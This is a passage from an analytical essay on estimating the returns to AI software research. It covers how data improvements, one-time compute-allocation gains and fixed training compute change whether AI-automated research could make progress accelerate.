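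### Removing the data share

An invented example makes the size of the problem clear. Let efficiency grow 3 times a year, a log rate of 1.10, and let effort grow at a log rate of 0.9, or about 2.5 times a year. Then r is 1.10/0.9 = 1.22. If data accounts for a share s of the growth in efficiency, and we remove it without changing anything else, what remains is

$$r_{\text{model}} = (1-s)\,\frac{g_A}{g_E}$$

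| Data's share of progress | Growth in efficiency that remains | r |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| 11% | 0.98 | 1.09 |
| 18% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 72% | 0.31 | 0.34 |

The 11 percent figure is the share of the 22,000-fold total that a threefold data gain accounts for on a log scale (ln 3/ln 22,000). The 72 percent figure is the average share across the grid of recipes and corpora. A data share above 18 percent puts r below the threshold.

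Applying the 72 percent to a rate of 3 times a year assumes that all software progress has the same mix as the progress in the grid, where efficiency grew only 1.57 times a year. Data contributed a log rate of about 0.32 in the grid. If all progress outside the grid came from better models, removing data leaves an r of 0.86, which is much higher than 0.34 but still below 1.

The data share also changes how useful AI systems would have to be for progress to sustain its own acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues say this happens when the product of three numbers exceeds 1: the response of research effort to AI capabilities, the response of capabilities to efficiency, and r. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which builds on the capability score of Ho, Denain and colleagues, and estimate the response of capabilities to efficiency at about 6.5. If r is 1, each extra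 point on the index has to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual productivity gain at 9 percent per point. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive, and the estimate spreads that gain over the 16 points Anthropic's models had gained since early 2025. Cunningham and colleagues think even 9 percent is too high, because the fourfold figure is probably an overestimate. If model research alone drove the loop and produced 28 percent of past progress, the requirement would rise from 0.15 to about 0.55 in log terms, six times the estimate.

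### Who did the data work

Subtracting the data share is often a mistake. If the researchers counted in the effort figure split their time between optimisers and text filters, removing the filters' gains while still counting the hours spent on them makes research look less productive than it was. Those gains should therefore stay in, which leaves r at 1.22.

If contractors outside the effort figure wrote the data, r does need correcting, but subtracting the gains is only one way to do it. The other is to add the missing work to effort. With the spending weights of Cunningham and colleagues, and w for the contractors' share of all research spending, effort grows at

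$$g_E = (1-w)\,g_{\text{counted}} + w\,g_{\text{outside}}$$

The result depends on how fast the outside work grew as well as on its size:

| Outside data work's share of spending | Its growth per year | Growth of all effort (log rate) | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5× | 0.90 | 1.22 |
| 20% | 3.5× | 0.97 | 1.13 |
| 40% | 3.5× | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 10× | 1.18 | 0.93 |

Adding outside data work leaves r unchanged if that work grew as fast as everything else, however much companies spent on it. Beren Millidge guessed that data spending grows by a factor of 3 to 4 a year. At that rate, the correction is modest, and r stays above 1 in the example even if data work takes 40 percent of spending. If data work takes 20 percent, outside work would have to grow by a factor of about 6.6 a year to bring r down to 1.

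Spending growth must be adjusted for prices before it goes into the formula. A company that pays twice as much for the same hour of an expert's time has not doubled its effort. But if it replaces casual workers with doctors, part of the extra pay buys more effort per hour, for the same reason that Jorgenson and Griliches counted an educated worker's hour as more labour.

Separating the two kinds of research can raise the estimated returns to model research. If companies moved people towards data, the number working on models grew more slowly than the total. Suppose effort on models grew at a log rate of 0.6 instead of 0.9. With a data share of 11 percent, r for model research is then 0.98/0.6, or 1.63, above the original 1.22. With a share of 72 percent, it is 0.51, and it would reach 1 only if effort on models had grown by no more than about 36 percent a year.

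Choosing between these corrections requires knowing who worked on what, and companies do not publish this information. The public figures are mostly total headcounts, which do not separate researchers from other employees or data researchers from model researchers. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish more detailed staff numbers and their spending on data.

### Allocation gains happen once

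Correcting the split of compute between parameters and tokens raises the level of efficiency once. In the law for ideas, r describes what continuing research effort produces, so this one-time jump distorts the estimate of r, and distorts it more when the data cover a shorter period.

Erdil and colleagues describe the same problem in estimates for whole economies. If part of productivity growth came from better use of existing resources, less of it came from new ideas, and r is lower. For language models, measured efficiency is the efficiency of the recipe and data divided by the excess factor, which is the compute a run used relative to an optimal run with the same loss. When the excess factor falls to 1, measured efficiency rises even if the recipe and data stay the same.

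GPT-3's excess factor was 1.6 with the corrected constants and 3.0 with the original ones. If the rate of 3 times a year in the worked example includes the removal of that excess, taking it out gives:

| Allocation gain | Share of two years' growth | r over two years | Share of ten years' growth | r over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 21% | 0.96 | 4% | 1.17 |
| 3.0 | 50% | 0.61 | 10% | 1.10 |

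Better compute allocation could account for half of the growth in an estimate that covers only 2020 to 2022, from GPT-3 to Chinchilla, although a fifth is more likely. It accounts for very little of the growth in an estimate that covers a decade.

Subtracting allocation gains is right only for estimators that include them, such as those that track total compute. To the extent that Ho and colleagues' regression already accounts for allocation, subtracting these gains again would make r too low.

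Some data gains also happen only once. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that filtering pre-training text improved models only once, while companies may be able to keep producing more post-training data. If so, an estimate of r for the future should exclude the filtering gains and keep the rest, even if the researchers counted in the estimate did all the work.

### Two kinds of research in one loop

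A forecast depends less on who did the data work in the past than on who will do it once AI systems do the research. Suppose total efficiency is the product of a model part and a data part, A = A_model × A_data, and each part follows its own version of the law, with returns r_model and r_data.

On a path of constant growth, each part grows at its own r times the growth of the effort behind it. If AI labour does both kinds of work on a fixed stock of chips, both kinds of effort grow at the rate g_A, so that

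$$g_{\text{model}} = r_{\text{model}}\,g_A, \qquad g_{\text{data}} = r_{\text{data}}\,g_A$$

The two growth rates add up to g_A, which gives

$$g_A = (r_{\text{model}} + r_{\text{data}})\,g_A$$

This can hold only if the returns add up to exactly 1. If they add up to more, each round of improvement leads to faster growth in the next, and progress accelerates. The condition is therefore

$$r_{\text{model}} + r_{\text{data}} > 1$$

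Returns to neither kind of research have to exceed 1 on their own, because better models also help with data work, and better data improves the systems that do model research. Cunningham and colleagues' method for two linked kinds of research gives the same condition.

In the worked example, with a data share of 72 percent and one team producing both kinds of gain, r_model is 0.34 and r_data is 0.88. These sum to the original 1.22, so progress accelerates if AI can do all the data work.

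If data gains instead depend on inputs that AI labour cannot supply, such as human experts or records of real jobs, r_data no longer matters and the condition for acceleration becomes r_model > 1. Progress still accelerates with a data share of 11 percent, which gives an r_model of 1.09, but not with a share of 72 percent.

Progress could still be fast without accelerating. If r_model is 0.34 and people outside the loop keep adding data gains at the past log rate of 0.79 a year, efficiency growth settles at a log rate of 0.79/(1 − 0.34) = 1.20, or about 3.3 times a year. This is slightly faster than the 3 times a year before automation, but it lasts only as long as the outside data work keeps growing.

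AI might also do part of the data work. If a 1 percent increase in AI labour raises effective data effort by φ percent, the condition is

$$r_{\text{model}} + \varphi\,r_{\text{data}} > 1$$

With returns of 0.34 and 0.88, φ has to exceed 0.75 for progress to accelerate, which means AI would have to take over most of the data work.

Better AI systems also earn more revenue, which pays for more expert data and compute, and these improve the next systems. Cunningham and colleagues include this revenue loop in a larger version of their model, where it can help progress accelerate even if algorithmic research cannot do so alone. They expect it to work more slowly than the research loop. It also breaks the assumption of a fixed stock of chips, since a company with more revenue can buy more.

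The simple sum assumes that model and data gains multiply. In the grid, they overlapped by a factor of about 3, so the sum may overstate their combined effect. A more serious problem would arise if one kind of gain became useless without the other. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system with two necessary processes whose compute requirements add up. Suppose that each needs 50 units and AI reduces the requirement for only one. Even if that process ends up needing no compute, the total falls only from 100 to 50. Progress speeds up and then stalls, which they call a growth spurt. This could happen if AI systems improved recipes quickly but not data.

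### Whether AI could do the data work

Ryan Greenblatt argues that automated researchers could simply test many of the past improvements to pre-training data, which supports including r_data. An AI system could propose a filter, train a small model on the text the filter keeps, and compare the scores. These tests need little human judgement and can take little compute, like the short training runs that Wang and colleagues used for Ultra-FineWeb.

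Cheap tests do not guarantee lasting gains. Cunningham and colleagues report a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up training in the NanoGPT speedrun. Human contributors' labour costs about $2,500 for each 1 percent gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. The agents' results come from a single run, and they are only indirect evidence about data work because the competition fixes the corpus. Still, they suggest that automated trial and error can use up the easy improvements quickly.

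Researchers who rely on small tests can also pick the wrong corpus, because the best filter becomes less strict as compute grows. Checking the choice at full size takes much more compute, and an automated research team with a fixed stock of chips could not add any. Greenblatt's argument is therefore strongest for improvements that rank the same on small and large models.

Another difficulty is that past improvements have brought training data closer to the best that people can produce, as Forethought points out in its essay on data bottlenecks. Filters remove text far below that level, while demonstrations by paid specialists come close to it. OpenAI has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build example financial models. Once AI systems exceed the best humans, they will have to construct better examples themselves, which may be harder than collecting what experts already know.

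Forethought expects this to slow progress but not to stop it from accelerating. If every step takes 50 percent longer, any step that would have been shorter than the one before it will still be shorter. In the law for ideas, this amounts to cutting θ by a third and leaving λ and β unchanged. Since r depends only on λ and β, it stays the same.

That conclusion holds only if the handicap stays the same at every step. If superhuman data becomes harder and harder to construct, β for data work rises and r_data falls. In the worked example with a 72 percent data share, r_data can fall by a quarter, from 0.88 to 0.66, before the sum drops to 1. Past data gains mostly occurred below the human level, so they are weak evidence about which case applies.

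Forethought gives two reasons for expecting the effect to be small. First, setting a hard problem and checking the answer is usually easier than solving it, so AI systems can learn from tasks beyond the best human examples. Second, data quality has been approaching the human level in many areas. Forethought considers it plausible that progress in those areas has not slowed, in which case the human-level ceiling may matter little. Forethought would be surprised if data bottlenecks made the whole acceleration take more than twice as long. In their note on the METR website, Whitfill and Cunningham list data among several possible bottlenecks and do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

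Forethought is less concerned about the amount of data, since researchers can reuse the same text in every experiment and software progress means getting the same performance from less data. This applies to research on recipes, but research into what new text adds to a corpus still needs new text.

### When training compute stops growing

The feedback loop is assumed to run on a fixed stock of chips, but past software progress happened while training runs grew enormously. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho discusses two corrections to r, one that raises it and one that lowers it.

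Ho's first correction raises r. He expects r to increase several-fold if software progress is 10 times a year instead of 3. But r depends on the logarithm of that rate, so it roughly doubles for the same growth in effort. He is also unsure how fast progress was before the recent growth in post-training.

The second correction lowers r because models of the feedback loop attribute all measured progress to research, although some of it came from using scale-dependent methods at larger and larger budgets. In Forethought's example, if progress would have been half as fast with constant training compute, r is half as large. The doubling times derived from Gundlach and colleagues, 7 months with growing budgets and 13 months at constant compute, imply a similar reduction.

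| Software progress | r as measured | r if half the progress needed larger training runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 1.22 | 0.61 |
| 10× a year | 2.56 | 1.28 |

The two corrections almost cancel. Ho still came to think a self-sustaining acceleration was less likely than he had before, because he expects large improvements at fixed compute to be hard to find, but he does not think the bottleneck is strong enough to rule it out.

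Halving r also assumes that research at fixed compute would resemble past research. Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms explain that it might not, because larger budgets may make new methods possible. The gains available at a scale nobody has explored could be larger or smaller than those already found. A bigger advantage is also easier to notice in an experiment. If compute grew a lot and then stopped, researchers might still have many of the newly possible methods left to discover.

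Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found so many methods that favour large training runs because companies kept making their runs larger. If compute stopped growing, researchers, human or automated, would have a reason to look for methods that work well in small runs. But if better algorithms help only with more training compute, capabilities would level off however good the research became.

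Data may depend less on scale. Ho notes that AI capabilities improved over the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent methods do. He suggests that better reinforcement-learning environments alone could drive an acceleration. If so, data's share of progress would be higher at fixed compute than it has been historically, and r_data would matter more.

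There is little evidence on how the value of better training data depends on compute. The benefit of strict filtering shrinks as compute grows. By contrast, reinforcement learning works poorly in small models because they rarely succeed at the tasks, according to Forethought's notes. Part of the value of training environments may therefore come from larger training runs, but no published experiment measures how much.
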